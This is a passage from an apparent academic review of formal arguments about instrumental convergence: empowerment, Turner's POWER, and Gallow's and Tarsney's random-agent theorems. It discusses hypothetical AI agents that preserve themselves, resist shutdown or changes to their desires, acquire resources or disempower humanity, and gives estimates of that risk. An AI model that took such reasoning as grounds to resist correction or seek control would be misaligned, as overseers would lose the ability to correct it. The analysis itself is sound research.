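These results are maps of empowerment, and no agent acted to increase it. An agent that did would tend to move toward the pushable box and the well-connected parts of the maze. In another pair of experiments, Klyubin and colleagues did maximize empowerment, using an evolutionary algorithm to design an agent's body. A source at the centre of a grid gave off a signal, and the agent's sensor registered which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. The algorithm varied the points at random and kept the layouts that gave the most four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each point. For an agent starting at the source, the algorithm found a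 layout that roughly recorded the agent's position and gave 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 readings. Far from the source, the best layouts recorded only its direction and gave 2.81 to 3.25 bits.

When the algorithm instead designed the agent's movements for a fixed sensor with 16 readings, four possible movements were enough to give the full 4 bits near the source. Further away, the agent could not get around the source in time, and the algorithm cut the movements to two or three.

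Maximizing empowerment can also preserve useless abilities. If eyes take resources to maintain, an animal that lives in total darkness should lose them. But Klyubin and colleagues note that an animal able to produce a visible flash would keep both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash were useless.

### Control as the objective

In empowerment research, control is the agent's objective, whereas the other derivations are meant to show that an agent with a different goal will pursue control as a means to it. An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks control because its designers gave it that aim, just as Omohundro's chess robot tries to win at chess. The behaviour of an empowerment maximizer is therefore no evidence about whether the chess robot would seek control.

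Klyubin and colleagues suggest modelling a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent maximizing empowerment then has a natural drive to avoid death. This drive follows from the objective and the way the model represents death, whereas Omohundro tried to derive self-preservation from goals that do not include survival.

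There are still arguments for adopting the objective. Klyubin and colleagues mention chimpanzees that benefit from high status, people who pursue money, and the board game Othello, in which players should prefer to have more moves available. They suggest that anyone who does not know what to do should choose actions that lead to more status, power, money and control. This is very close to the instrumental convergence thesis, but they support it with examples rather than a derivation. Salge and colleagues compare empowerment to owning a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to have even with no bottle to open.

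Salge and colleagues also propose an evolutionary explanation. An organism cannot work out how each choice will affect its survival and reproduction, so evolution may have produced organisms that keep their options open instead. This explanation treats control as a means to only one goal, reproductive success. A further hypothesis is that maximizing empowerment makes an AI system behave in ways that help with a range of tasks. Salge and colleagues say that the evidence for these hypotheses is not yet conclusive, and they warn that the method fails when the desired state has low empowerment. For example, a robot that maximized empowerment would not park itself in a narrow dead end.

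In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in physics, a causal entropic force that would push a system toward states from which a greater variety of future paths is possible. Salge and colleagues think this could explain how a simple forerunner of empowerment arises from physics, provided that physicists can first derive the principle of maximum entropy production from more basic laws, but they report that attempts to do so have failed. Everyday experience also seems to count against a general force of this kind, since a pole balanced on its end falls over even though more could happen to it while it was upright. Even if such a force existed, it would act on a system regardless of its goals, so it would not show that having goals gives an agent a reason to seek control.

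### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Empowerment and POWER rank states the same way in the simplest cases. If an agent can go directly and reliably to any of k permanent states, its empowerment is log2 k, and its POWER with independent uniform rewards is k/(k + 1). Both rise with k. Turner and colleagues describe two kinds of case in which the measures rank states differently, and small examples can show both.

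Suppose an agent at X must go to L or R, and from either must return to X. Its empowerment is 1 bit over an odd number of steps, because it can end in L or R, and 0 over an even number, because it always ends at X. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as the horizon gets longer. POWER does converge as γ approaches 1, because it averages over time. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent spends half its time at X, where the average reward is 1/2, and half at the better of L and R, where it is 2/3, so POWER approaches 7/12.

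The other kind of case involves control over the route. An agent enters one of two rooms and then settles permanently in one of two gardens. In the first building, each room opens onto its own garden, while in the second, each room opens onto both gardens. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings at every horizon, because the agent can be in either of two places after any number of steps. Yet if the left room and the right garden each have a reward of 1 and everywhere else has 0, only an agent in the second building can collect both rewards. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

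These disagreements arise because empowerment, as Klyubin and colleagues calculate it, depends on the agent's state at a single moment. Turner and colleagues mention the alternative of using the whole sequence of states, which would give 1 bit in the first building and 2 in the second. They still think POWER is better suited to Markov decision processes, because its definition uses optimal value.

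POWER and empowerment can still disagree when the whole sequence is used. The noisy hub has 0.66 bits of empowerment, while a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two permanent states has 1 bit. With uniform rewards, the reliable state has a POWER of 2/3, or 0.667. At the noisy hub, the agent aims for the best of three states, reaching it with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The average rewards of the best, middle and worst states are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so POWER is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.675. The noisy hub therefore has slightly more POWER and much less empowerment. The agent still gets some reward when it misses its target, but the chance of a miss makes it much harder to infer its action from the final state.

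### From empowerment to instrumental convergence

To derive instrumental convergence from empowerment, someone would have to prove that agents with many different goals do better in states with more empowerment, and then that such agents would choose actions leading to those states. The gap between these two claims is the same as the one between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and recent work is mostly about Goal Realization.

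Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, studied assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. They use effective empowerment, which measures the influence of the actions someone actually takes, rather than the maximum influence over all the mixtures of actions they could have taken. They prove that, under certain assumptions and for a long enough horizon, maximizing effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward across possible reward functions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) has a similar theorem about how well an agent can do on a randomly chosen new reward function without further training.

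The proof uses the fact that the larger of two returns equals their average plus half the gap between them. If two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, the gap is zero under every reward function, so the choice between them has no value. The gap tends to be larger when the resulting states differ more, which is also when the actions carry more information about those states.

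The connection depends on the distribution of reward functions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* draws each state's reward independently from a normal distribution, so every difference between states matters for some goals. If all states have the same weight, this distribution satisfies the symmetry assumption.

The weights are meant to stop the results from depending on how finely the modeller divides the states. A state with weight b has a reward with variance 1/b. Suppose there are two states, each with weight 1/2, and a policy spends shares p1 and p2 of its time in them. The variance of its return is 2p1² + 2p2². If we split the second state into halves with weight 1/4 each, and the policy spends p2/2 in each, the halves contribute 2 × 4 × (p2/2)² = 2p2², the same as before. This works only if the agent cannot choose between the halves. If it could spend all of p2 in one of them, the contribution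 would be 4p2². The weights therefore correct for describing the same states more finely, but not for Dreamland, where the agent can choose among the extra states.

Goals that ignore most of the differences between states are a harder problem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has one of four goals and can act for three steps. An assistant can either give the person control of seven switches that are irrelevant to all the goals, or disable the switches and let the person reach any of the goals. With the switches, the person can flip one or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of states, or 9 bits. Without them, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which allows 13 sequences, or 3.70 bits.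 An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach. It would make the same choice if only final states counted, since the switches would then give 6 bits and the goals 2.32.

They also prove a result in the other direction, for goals that cannot be achieved together. If a person is likely to achieve whichever goal they have, an observer can usually work out the goal from what happens. Information about the goal can reach the world only through the person's actions, so those actions must have at least that much influence. Someone who is certain to achieve any of four goals, for example, must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. Success across many goals therefore requires control, but control does not guarantee success. (The paper is a preprint, and its authors report that the language model Claude carried out the derivations, but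 the example with the switches is easy to check by hand.)

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random states, each with eight noisy actions and five possible outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. They compared empowerment with a quantity that rises with the average chance of achieving a goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures ranked two states in the same order about 79 per cent of the time. These simulations make agreement more likely because they contain nothing like the irrelevant switches.

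In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) looked for the connection in language models that browse websites and use software. They estimated effective empowerment from records of what the agents did and saw, and compared it with average reward across many tasks. On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, the rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 for three of the four kinds of site. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, and the correlation for all four together was only 0.39. This evidence is limited because they compared only four models on WebArena, and those models are now fairly old.

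Some of the mismatches resemble the problem with the switches. One model left the simulated version of Reddit for outside websites in 40 per cent of its attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it do its tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, smaller models had higher estimates because they made up invalid commands and received varied error messages.

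Even a perfect correlation across models would not show that seeking control helps a given agent, because greater capability could give a model both more influence and more success. Song and colleagues' login experiment is more relevant. They changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could do its tasks. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative even though true empowerment cannot.) The agent gained control as a means to its tasks, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But the researchers had made logging in necessary for those tasks, so the result does not show how many other goals would give an agent a reason to log in.

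None of this work proves that agents with many different goals would choose the option with more empowerment, and in some environments they would not. In Turner and colleagues' detour example, the state with more POWER gives access to more long-run outcomes, so it also has more empowerment over a long enough horizon. But going there is optimal with probability only 1/3.

A bridging theorem therefore needs a condition that rules out detours like this one. The condition holds at a fork where a patient agent's actions lead to separate sets of permanent states that it can reliably reach. Under the symmetry assumption, the branch with more of these states is more likely to be optimal, and it also has more empowerment. But this result follows from Turner and colleagues' way of counting outcomes, and empowerment adds only the logarithm of that count.

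## Decision-theoretic results for agents with random goals

Philosophers have also derived conclusions about power by drawing an expected-utility maximizer's utility function at random and working out which options the agent would probably choose. This method uses neither Markov decision processes nor information theory. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney concludes that it contains at least an element of truth. Their theorems are compatible because Gallow and Tarsney draw the utility function differently and describe outcomes in different amounts of detail.

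### How Gallow samples desires

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function D that gives each possible world a number. The better a world satisfies those desires, the higher its number. A world is a complete way history could go, so an agent can have desires about worlds in which it dies early or never exists.

Gallow proves that when two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour each of them over the other. This is compatible with the thesis, which is about what agents are likely to pursue. Gallow therefore needs a probability distribution over desire functions, and uses one with three properties:

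- The expected value of D is the same number, μ, at every world.
- At each world, D is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- The values at different worlds are independent, so knowing how much the agent likes one world tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

It follows that in any one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A. Suppose we reflect a desire function around μ, so that a world valued at 3 above μ is now valued at 3 below it. The reflected function is as likely as the original, and it reverses the preference between A and B. This holds for every pair of acts, including seizing the world's power stations and doing nothing. Since the agent chooses an act only if it beats every alternative, no act can have a probability above 1/2 of being chosen.

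When there are three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others. In comments on a 2023 draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that a "bias" toward an act only means that its probability is greater than 1/N, where N is the number of available acts. If there are 100 acts and one has a probability of 0.02, there is a bias toward it, but the agent has a 98% chance of doing something else.

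### The bias toward leaving less to chance

The expected utility of an act is an average over the worlds it might lead to. Averages of independent quantities tend to be closer to the mean than the quantities themselves, so an act that might lead to many different worlds usually has an expected utility near the mean, μ. Such an act is seldom the best or the worst option.

Gallow makes this exact for desires that follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread at every world. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then proportional to

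‖P‖ = the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds the act might lead to.

Suppose an agent's utility for each outcome is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then 1 if the act has a certain result, and √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 if it has two equally likely results. If the agent has two certain acts and one uncertain act, with no results in common, the uncertain act is best with probability 0.30 and each certain act with probability 0.35.

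If the uncertain act could instead lead to an enormous number of equally likely worlds, its expected utility would almost always be very close to μ. The act would then be best only when both certain results were worse than μ, which has a probability of about 1/4. Gallow proves that the probability cannot be lower than 1/4. With n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n − 1) of being best, though for 20 acts this minimum is only about two in a million.

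These results assume what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, in which the description of each world includes which act the agent chose, so no world can result from two different acts. In a small-world decision, the agent might care only about whether it gets tea or coffee, and tossing a coin to choose between them could never be better than both. In the grand-world version, the agent might enjoy the suspense and prefer the coin toss to either drink. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculation to disempower humanity, and a model should not rule this out in advance.

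The bias toward certainty is not clearly connected to the goals on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may even leave more to chance, because the agent cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards. The future might also be harder to predict if a very disruptive agent survives than if it is destroyed.

### The biases toward keeping desires and having more choices

Gallow describes a game in which an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes, and an agent that turns down the first nine must take the last. If its desires for the prizes are independent and have the same distribution, each prize is its favourite with probability 1/10, so it waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

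Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best. It probably waits on the first day because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and makes its first choice in light of them. It compares today's prize with the best of the other nine, which is likely to be better. The bias exists on both theories, although Gallow sees no reason to expect it to be equally large in every decision.

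A similar mechanism produces the bias toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. Changing its desires leads to one world, where it has the new desires and gets a, while keeping them lets it choose between two worlds, one with a and one with b. If the values of these three worlds are independent and identically distributed, there is a 2/3 probability that the best one is a world where the agent keeps its desires, so it keeps them with that probability. If it cared only about whether it gets a or b, keeping its desires would never be worse and would be strictly better half the time.

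From the agent's present point of view, adopting the new desires takes away a choice. Gallow expects the same of many other decisions, but not all, because an agent can sometimes best achieve its current goals by changing them.

Having more choices is also different from surviving. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option or play Russian roulette, with a 1/6 chance of death each round. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose it can play at most ten rounds. There are eleven plans, from playing no rounds to playing all ten, and ten of them begin with playing. If all eleven are equally likely, the agent plays at least once with probability 10/11 and dies with probability 0.53.

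The plans are not equally likely under Gallow's assumptions, because playing more rounds leaves more to chance. But the safe plan still cannot have a probability above 1/2, since the agent is as likely to prefer playing exactly one round. The example assumes that worlds where the agent dies are no worse, on average, than worlds where it lives. That would be strange for an agent with work to do, but it is hard to object to if we are supposed to know nothing about what the agent wants.

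The bias toward more choices can also conflict with the bias toward certainty. Suppose going left lets an agent choose between two certain outcomes, while going right lets it choose between three plans, each of which could lead to any of an enormous number of equally likely worlds. Three of the five plans begin with going right, but their expected utilities are all very close to μ, so going right is best only when both certain outcomes are worse than μ. With normally distributed desires, the probability of this is about 1/4. In comments on the draft, Gallow makes the same point about plans that seek power, which may be more numerous but individually less predictable. Gallow does not know which effect would be larger in a realistic decision.

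### Counting whole plans or first actions

One commenter on the draft objected to using comparisons between pairs of acts as evidence about technology. In the commenter's example, an agent can either make a million small changes to the world, or improve its technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. A given plan of the first kind is as likely to be better than a given plan of the second kind as to be worse. But the question is how likely the best plan is to begin with improving technology. Almost all the plans that are best for some goal could begin that way, even if no plan has an advantage over any other in a pairwise comparison.

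This is right, and Gallow's own game with the prizes uses the same reasoning. In that game, waiting on the first day has a probability of 9/10, although each plan is as good a bet as any other. Comparing whole plans therefore cannot rule out a bias toward technology or resources as a first step. Such a bias still has to be shown, and that depends on how we draw the agent's desires.

A small version of the commenter's example illustrates this. An agent has two steps in which to move a marker along a line, starting at 0. It can move the marker by 1 in either direction at each step, or spend the first step on an upgrade and then move the marker by 10 in either direction. The marker ends at −2, 0 or 2 without the upgrade, and at −10 or 10 with it. If the agent's values for these five positions are independent and identically distributed, the upgrade is best with probability 2/5. But if nearby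 positions have nearly the same value, −2, 0 and 2 are in effect a single outcome, and the upgrade is best with probability close to 2/3.

The commenter had suggested drawing utilities from a Gaussian process, a random function that can give similar states similar values. Another commenter thought Gallow's independence assumption was very strongly violated in practice, because worlds that share features should have related values. The result about pairs of acts holds without this assumption, as long as each desire function is as likely as its reflection around μ. But the lower bound of 1/2^(n − 1) depends on it, because an act whose value always falls between those of two other acts can never be the best of the three. Independence also matters a great deal for technology, whose main benefit in this example is to let the agent reach places that differ more from one another.

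### Why Gallow doubts that the biases lead to catastrophe

Each of the three biases could seem to give an agent a reason to eliminate humanity. Without people, the world might be more predictable, nobody would try to change the agent's desires, and nobody could stop it from making further choices. Gallow answers each suggestion separately.

A plan to eliminate humanity might leave a lot to chance, even if the world would be predictable afterwards, because its success would depend on how people responded. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents often force one to make decisions. And people could help an agent satisfy its desires as well as threaten to change them. The agent might well resist being shut down to have its desires changed, but claiming that it would kill everyone is a further step.

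Gallow also emphasizes that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. This is a good point about the bias toward certainty, which can only make an act somewhat more probable than its competitors. It is less convincing for the bias toward more choices, under which waiting had a probability of 9/10.

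Tarsney notes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough cause for worry. Gallow's results do not give that figure for any realistic choice, because they leave open which options are available and how many first steps count as seeking power. Gallow therefore recommends empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

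### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney represents the agent's situation as a finite decision tree. Some branches depend on the agent's choice and others on chance, with known probabilities. There are at least three outcomes, and every path ends in one of them. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might face. Each strategy therefore gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls the list of these probabilities a lottery.

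Suppose the outcomes are X, Y and Z, and the agent can choose between X and Y. It can get the lottery (1, 0, 0), which is X for certain, or (0, 1, 0), which is Y for certain. By randomizing, it can also get any mixture of the two, such as (0.3, 0.7, 0). An expected-utility maximizer compares branches only by the set of lotteries each one makes available.

The distribution from which a "random agent" gets its utility function must satisfy the symmetry assumption and must not rule out any region of utility functions with a volume above zero. It must also give zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goals. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent, or good outcomes to be as common as bad ones.

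A ranking of situations can then be a weakly, strictly or absolutely convergent instrumental goal. It is weakly convergent if a random agent with two options is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that satisfies the three conditions.

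Tarsney gives four definitions of what it is for one option to confer more power than another, and proves a proposition about each.

| Definition | The option with more power | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | offers every lottery that the other does, and some more | Strict |
| Interiority | has all the other's lotteries in the interior of its own set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | satisfies inclusion after we relabel the other's outcomes | Weak |
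| Permuted interiority | satisfies interiority after we relabel the other's outcomes | Strict |

### Inclusion and interiority

Option inclusion also applies to sets of lotteries, so a set that contains another can never be worse. To prove strict convergence, Tarsney has to show that the larger set is sometimes better. The smaller set is convex because it contains every mixture of its own lotteries, so a hyperplane can separate it from any lottery that belongs only to the larger set. The vector perpendicular to that hyperplane corresponds to a utility function on which the extra lottery is better than everything in the smaller set. The same holds for slightly different utility functions, and together these have a probability above zero.

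For example, one option might let the agent choose between X and Y, and another between X, Y and Z. If the agent never values two outcomes equally, Z is its favourite with probability 1/3, and it then takes the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent between the two sets and chooses one at random. It therefore takes the larger set with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Ties disappear when the probabilities given by one option lie in the interior of the set of probabilities the agent can reach through the other. Suppose one option gives X, Y and Z a probability of 1/3 each, while the other gives each of them 0.2 and lets the agent distribute the remaining 0.4 as it likes. With the second option, the agent can match the 1/3 probabilities or shift them slightly in any direction. Unless it values all three outcomes equally, some shift is an improvement, so it chooses the second option.

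An agent may also accept a risk to get more power, and how much risk it accepts depends on its goals. If it values X at 1 and the others at 0, the two options are worth 1/3 and 0.6. It would give up the first option for a gamble that gives it Y with any probability below 4/9 and the second option otherwise. If it values X and Y at 1 and Z at 0, the options are worth 2/3 and 0.8, and it would accept only a chance below 1/6 of ending up with Z.

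The certainty of this result depends on what counts as an outcome. Both options must be able to lead to the same outcomes, and the agent must not care how it reaches them. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, every available act is uniquely best for infinitely many desire functions, so no ranking can be absolutely convergent. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would not seek it. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion seems no more likely than an attraction, so the weaker forms of convergence might still hold.

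We can check this by adding a random liking or disliking for each act to the example. If the difference between the agent's feelings about the two acts is as likely to be positive as negative, the agent is still more likely to choose more power than less, because its choice changes only if it prefers the other act by more than the gain. But if these feelings are usually much stronger than the gain, the probability is only slightly above 1/2. Much of the apparent disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney is therefore about how much agents care about the acts themselves.

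### Survival, information and Good's theorem

Tarsney thinks that inclusion and interiority cover several of the usual instrumental goals. A dead agent has only one lottery available. Survival satisfies inclusion if the agent could get that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. General-purpose resources, such as money or energy, can satisfy interiority if they help with every goal. Both claims are idealized. For example, an idle machine still takes up space and may worry its owner, so the result is not exactly what would have happened without it.

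The case for information relies on a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in the 1960s. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent's best choice, and raises it if the information might change which choice is best. Suppose a prize worth 10 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. An agent that picks a box now has an expected utility of 5. If it first gets a free hint that is right 80 per cent of the time, it can follow the hint and expect 8. It could also ignore the hint and still expect 5, so the hint cannot lower its expected utility. In Tarsney's terms, the hint adds a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the prize and removes no lotteries.

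The theorem assumes that the agent will use the information rationally and that getting it has no other effects. Gallow describes an agent that would pay to avoid information. The agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news. A perfect predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one over, and nothing otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction unless it pays 90 paperclips to remain ignorant.

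If the agent learns the prediction, it would refuse to hand over a paperclip, because doing so would only lose it one, and the predictor would have foreseen the refusal. If the agent does not learn the prediction, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that the prediction was favourable. A sophisticated agent therefore pays 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, since it expects 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips if it pays and none if it does not. A resolute agent would accept the information, hand over the paperclip anyway and keep 99.

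### Relabelling the outcomes

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely apply to them. The permuted definitions apply more widely, because they ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. Under these definitions, an agent that can get X for certain has as much power as one that can get Y for certain.

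Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, one option gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the first option's lottery into one of the second's, so the second option has more power in this sense. But the agent prefers the first option whenever it values X more than Y, and the second whenever it values Y more than X. Each case has a probability of 1/2, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to prefer the second option.

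Permuted interiority is strictly convergent. An agent with random goals is as likely to prefer the weaker option to its relabelled version as the reverse. But some agents prefer the weaker option only slightly, and the stronger option improves on the relabelled version by more than that difference. These agents prefer the stronger option to both, which makes it more likely overall that an agent prefers the stronger option to the weaker one.

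Choosing the stronger option is not absolutely convergent, because an agent may care only about outcomes that the weaker option makes more likely. Suppose the stronger option gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and lets the agent distribute the remaining 0.4 among them. The weaker option gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Swapping the weaker option's probabilities for X and Z gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is in the interior of the set of distributions the stronger option offers. But an agent that cares only about Z would choose the weaker option, which gives Z a probability of 0.6, while the stronger option can give it at most 0.5.

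The earlier choice between the hub and shutdown satisfies permuted inclusion, because the hub's options contain a copy of the shutdown option. It does not satisfy permuted interiority, because the certainty of A is at the edge of what the hub offers. These two results therefore establish only that a random agent is at least as likely to go to the hub as to shut down, which is weaker than the earlier figure of 3/4. (Tarsney mentions that some definitions weaker than permuted interiority are also strictly convergent.)

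### Why power has no complete ranking

All four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney's final proposition is that, unless we know more about how the agent gets its goals, no numerical measure of power can rank every pair and still predict which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof uses two options. With three outcomes, for example, the first option lets the agent remove one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The second lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

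| Agent's utilities | Remove one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome: 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One good outcome: 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent with one bad outcome wants to remove it, while an agent with one good outcome wants to make it more likely. A random agent will almost certainly choose to remove an outcome if nearly all agents are of the first kind, and to make one more likely if nearly all are of the second. Both distributions can satisfy the symmetry assumption, since the good or bad outcome is equally likely to be X, Y or Z. A complete ranking that puts either option above the other therefore gives a wrong prediction for one of these distributions. Ranking the options as equal also fails, because the agent would then have to be equally likely to choose either.

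Tarsney considers measuring power by the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over every set. With three outcomes there are eight sets, including the empty one. Removing an outcome scores 5.5/8 = 0.69, because the agent can then give any single outcome a probability of 1/2 and any pair a probability of 1. Raising an outcome scores 5.2/8 = 0.65, because the corresponding probabilities are 3/5 and 4/5. The measure therefore ranks removing an outcome higher, although every agent with one good outcome would prefer to raise one.

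The better option depends on the utility of the middle outcome, m, when the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. Removing the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + m)/2, and raising the probability of the best gives (3 + m)/5, so removing the worst is better when m is more than 1/3. If the utilities of the three outcomes are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, this happens with probability 2/3. A modeller who adopts that distribution can therefore rank the two options, but the ranking depends partly on the choice of distribution.

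Gallow's assumption that good and bad deviations are equally likely would also help. If every utility function is as likely as its reflection, m is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, so removing is at least as likely as raising to be the better option. But the orthogonality thesis doesn't support this assumption, and real goals may well be lopsided. For example, someone who wants a particular theorem proved may regard nearly every other outcome as equally useless.

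Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts choices in only some situations, though he expects it to be more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power.

### Kreps on preference for flexibility

Economists studied the value of keeping options open well before this debate. In a 1979 paper, David Kreps considered someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If she already knows she will want tea, a menu with tea and coffee is worth no more to her than a menu with only tea. Yet people often prefer the larger menu to a menu with only tea or only coffee, and Kreps worked out what properties such preferences must have.

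He assumes that the person can rank all menus consistently, and that adding items never makes a menu worse. He also assumes that if adding some items to a menu has no value, adding them still has no value once the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proves that preferences over a finite set of menus satisfy these assumptions exactly when we can represent the value of a menu as

V(menu) = the sum, over possible states s, of the highest U(item, s) on the menu.

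The states are the tastes that the person might have later. Suppose she might want only tea or only coffee, and getting what she wants has a value of 1. Each single-item menu then has a value of 1, and the menu with both has a value of 2. The person behaves as if she did not know which taste she would have.

This formula closely resembles POWER, which averages the best achievable value over many reward functions. But in Kreps's theorem the person choosing is uncertain about what they will want, whereas in the results about random agents the observer is uncertain and the agent knows exactly what it wants. An agent that knows it wants tea has no reason to pay for a larger menu if the smaller one includes tea, even though an observer who doesn't know this preference would expect the larger menu to suit it better.

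Kreps also assumes that more items never make a menu worse, so the theorem cannot show that rational agents will want flexibility. Someone who finds long menus tiring, or who expects to be tempted by dessert, can reasonably prefer a shorter one. The theorem explains what a preference for flexibility consists of in people who have it. It could help explain why an AI system uncertain about its own future goals would keep its options open, but Omohundro and Bostrom gave a different reason.

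### The assumptions of these results

Gallow and Tarsney share these assumptions:

- The agent maximizes expected utility and knows the probabilities that its options involve.
- There are finitely many worlds or outcomes.
- The agent's utility function comes from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance.

Gallow also assumes that values are independent, that a good deviation is as likely as a bad one and, for the bias toward certainty, that the distribution is normal. In Tarsney's model, the agent cares only about final outcomes and expects its utilities to stay the same.

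## What the derivations share and what happens when an assumption is dropped

The first step in Weisberg's method is to check whether a group of models share a result. The derivations of power-seeking share one only loosely, because they use different definitions of power and of what it means for agents to tend to seek it.

| Derivation | What counts as more power | What "tends to" means |
|---|---|---|
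| Omohundro and Bostrom | More of the things on their lists, such as resources, better reasoning and continued operation | It would help with many goals, so many capable agents are likely to pursue it |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | More resources, and so more possible actions | Every optimal strategy takes some, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| Turner and colleagues | A higher best value, averaged over reward functions | At least as many permutations of each reward function strictly favour it as strictly oppose it |
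| Turner and Tadepalli | A set of outcomes that contains n copies of the alternative | At least n times as many permutations favour it as oppose it |
| Krakovna and Kramar | No general measure; the result is about avoiding shutdown | At least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour it |
| Klyubin and colleagues | More bits of influence over later sensor readings | No claim about agents with other goals |
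| Gallow | No general measure; one result is about having more choices later | Its probability is above 1/N when there are N acts |
| Tarsney | A larger set of available lotteries, sometimes after relabelling outcomes | A random agent is at least as likely to choose it, more likely to, or certain to, depending on the definition |

An agent can tend to do something in several of these senses even though it probably won't do it. Suppose an agent must choose one of three doors, which lead to four, three and three permanent outcomes, and the values of the ten outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. The door with four outcomes is best with probability 0.4. This is more than 1/3, so Gallow would call it a bias, and the door also beats each of the others in Turner and colleagues' sense. But the agent will probably choose one of the other two doors.

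The disagreement about what power is goes deeper. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three notions:

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour and decisions.
- Goal robust power is being in a position to achieve one's own goal in many different circumstances.
- Goal agnostic power is being in a position to achieve a wide variety of goals, so that an observer who does not know the agent's goal would still expect it to succeed.

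Someone taking a bus to the airport has more goal-robust power if they also have money for a taxi. The President of the United States has enormous resource-control power but less goal-agnostic power than one might expect, because holding the office would make it hard to play professional baseball or avoid the press.

POWER and Tarsney's rankings both measure goal-agnostic power. Concern about AI is mostly about control of resources, which appears explicitly only in the verbal argument and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Levinstein and Rushing think that an AI with a distant goal would predictably seek goal-robust power, but that it is much less clear whether the AI would try to control what people need. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 per cent.

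The formal derivations therefore come closest to sharing a fairly modest result, which is that an agent whose goal we do not know is more likely to make the choice that leaves more outcomes available. This result supports a tendency to survive only if shutdown counts as one outcome or a few, and a tendency to acquire resources only if resources make more outcomes available.

### The assumptions compared

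Weisberg's second step is to look for the structure that produces the shared result. Seven assumptions seem to matter most:

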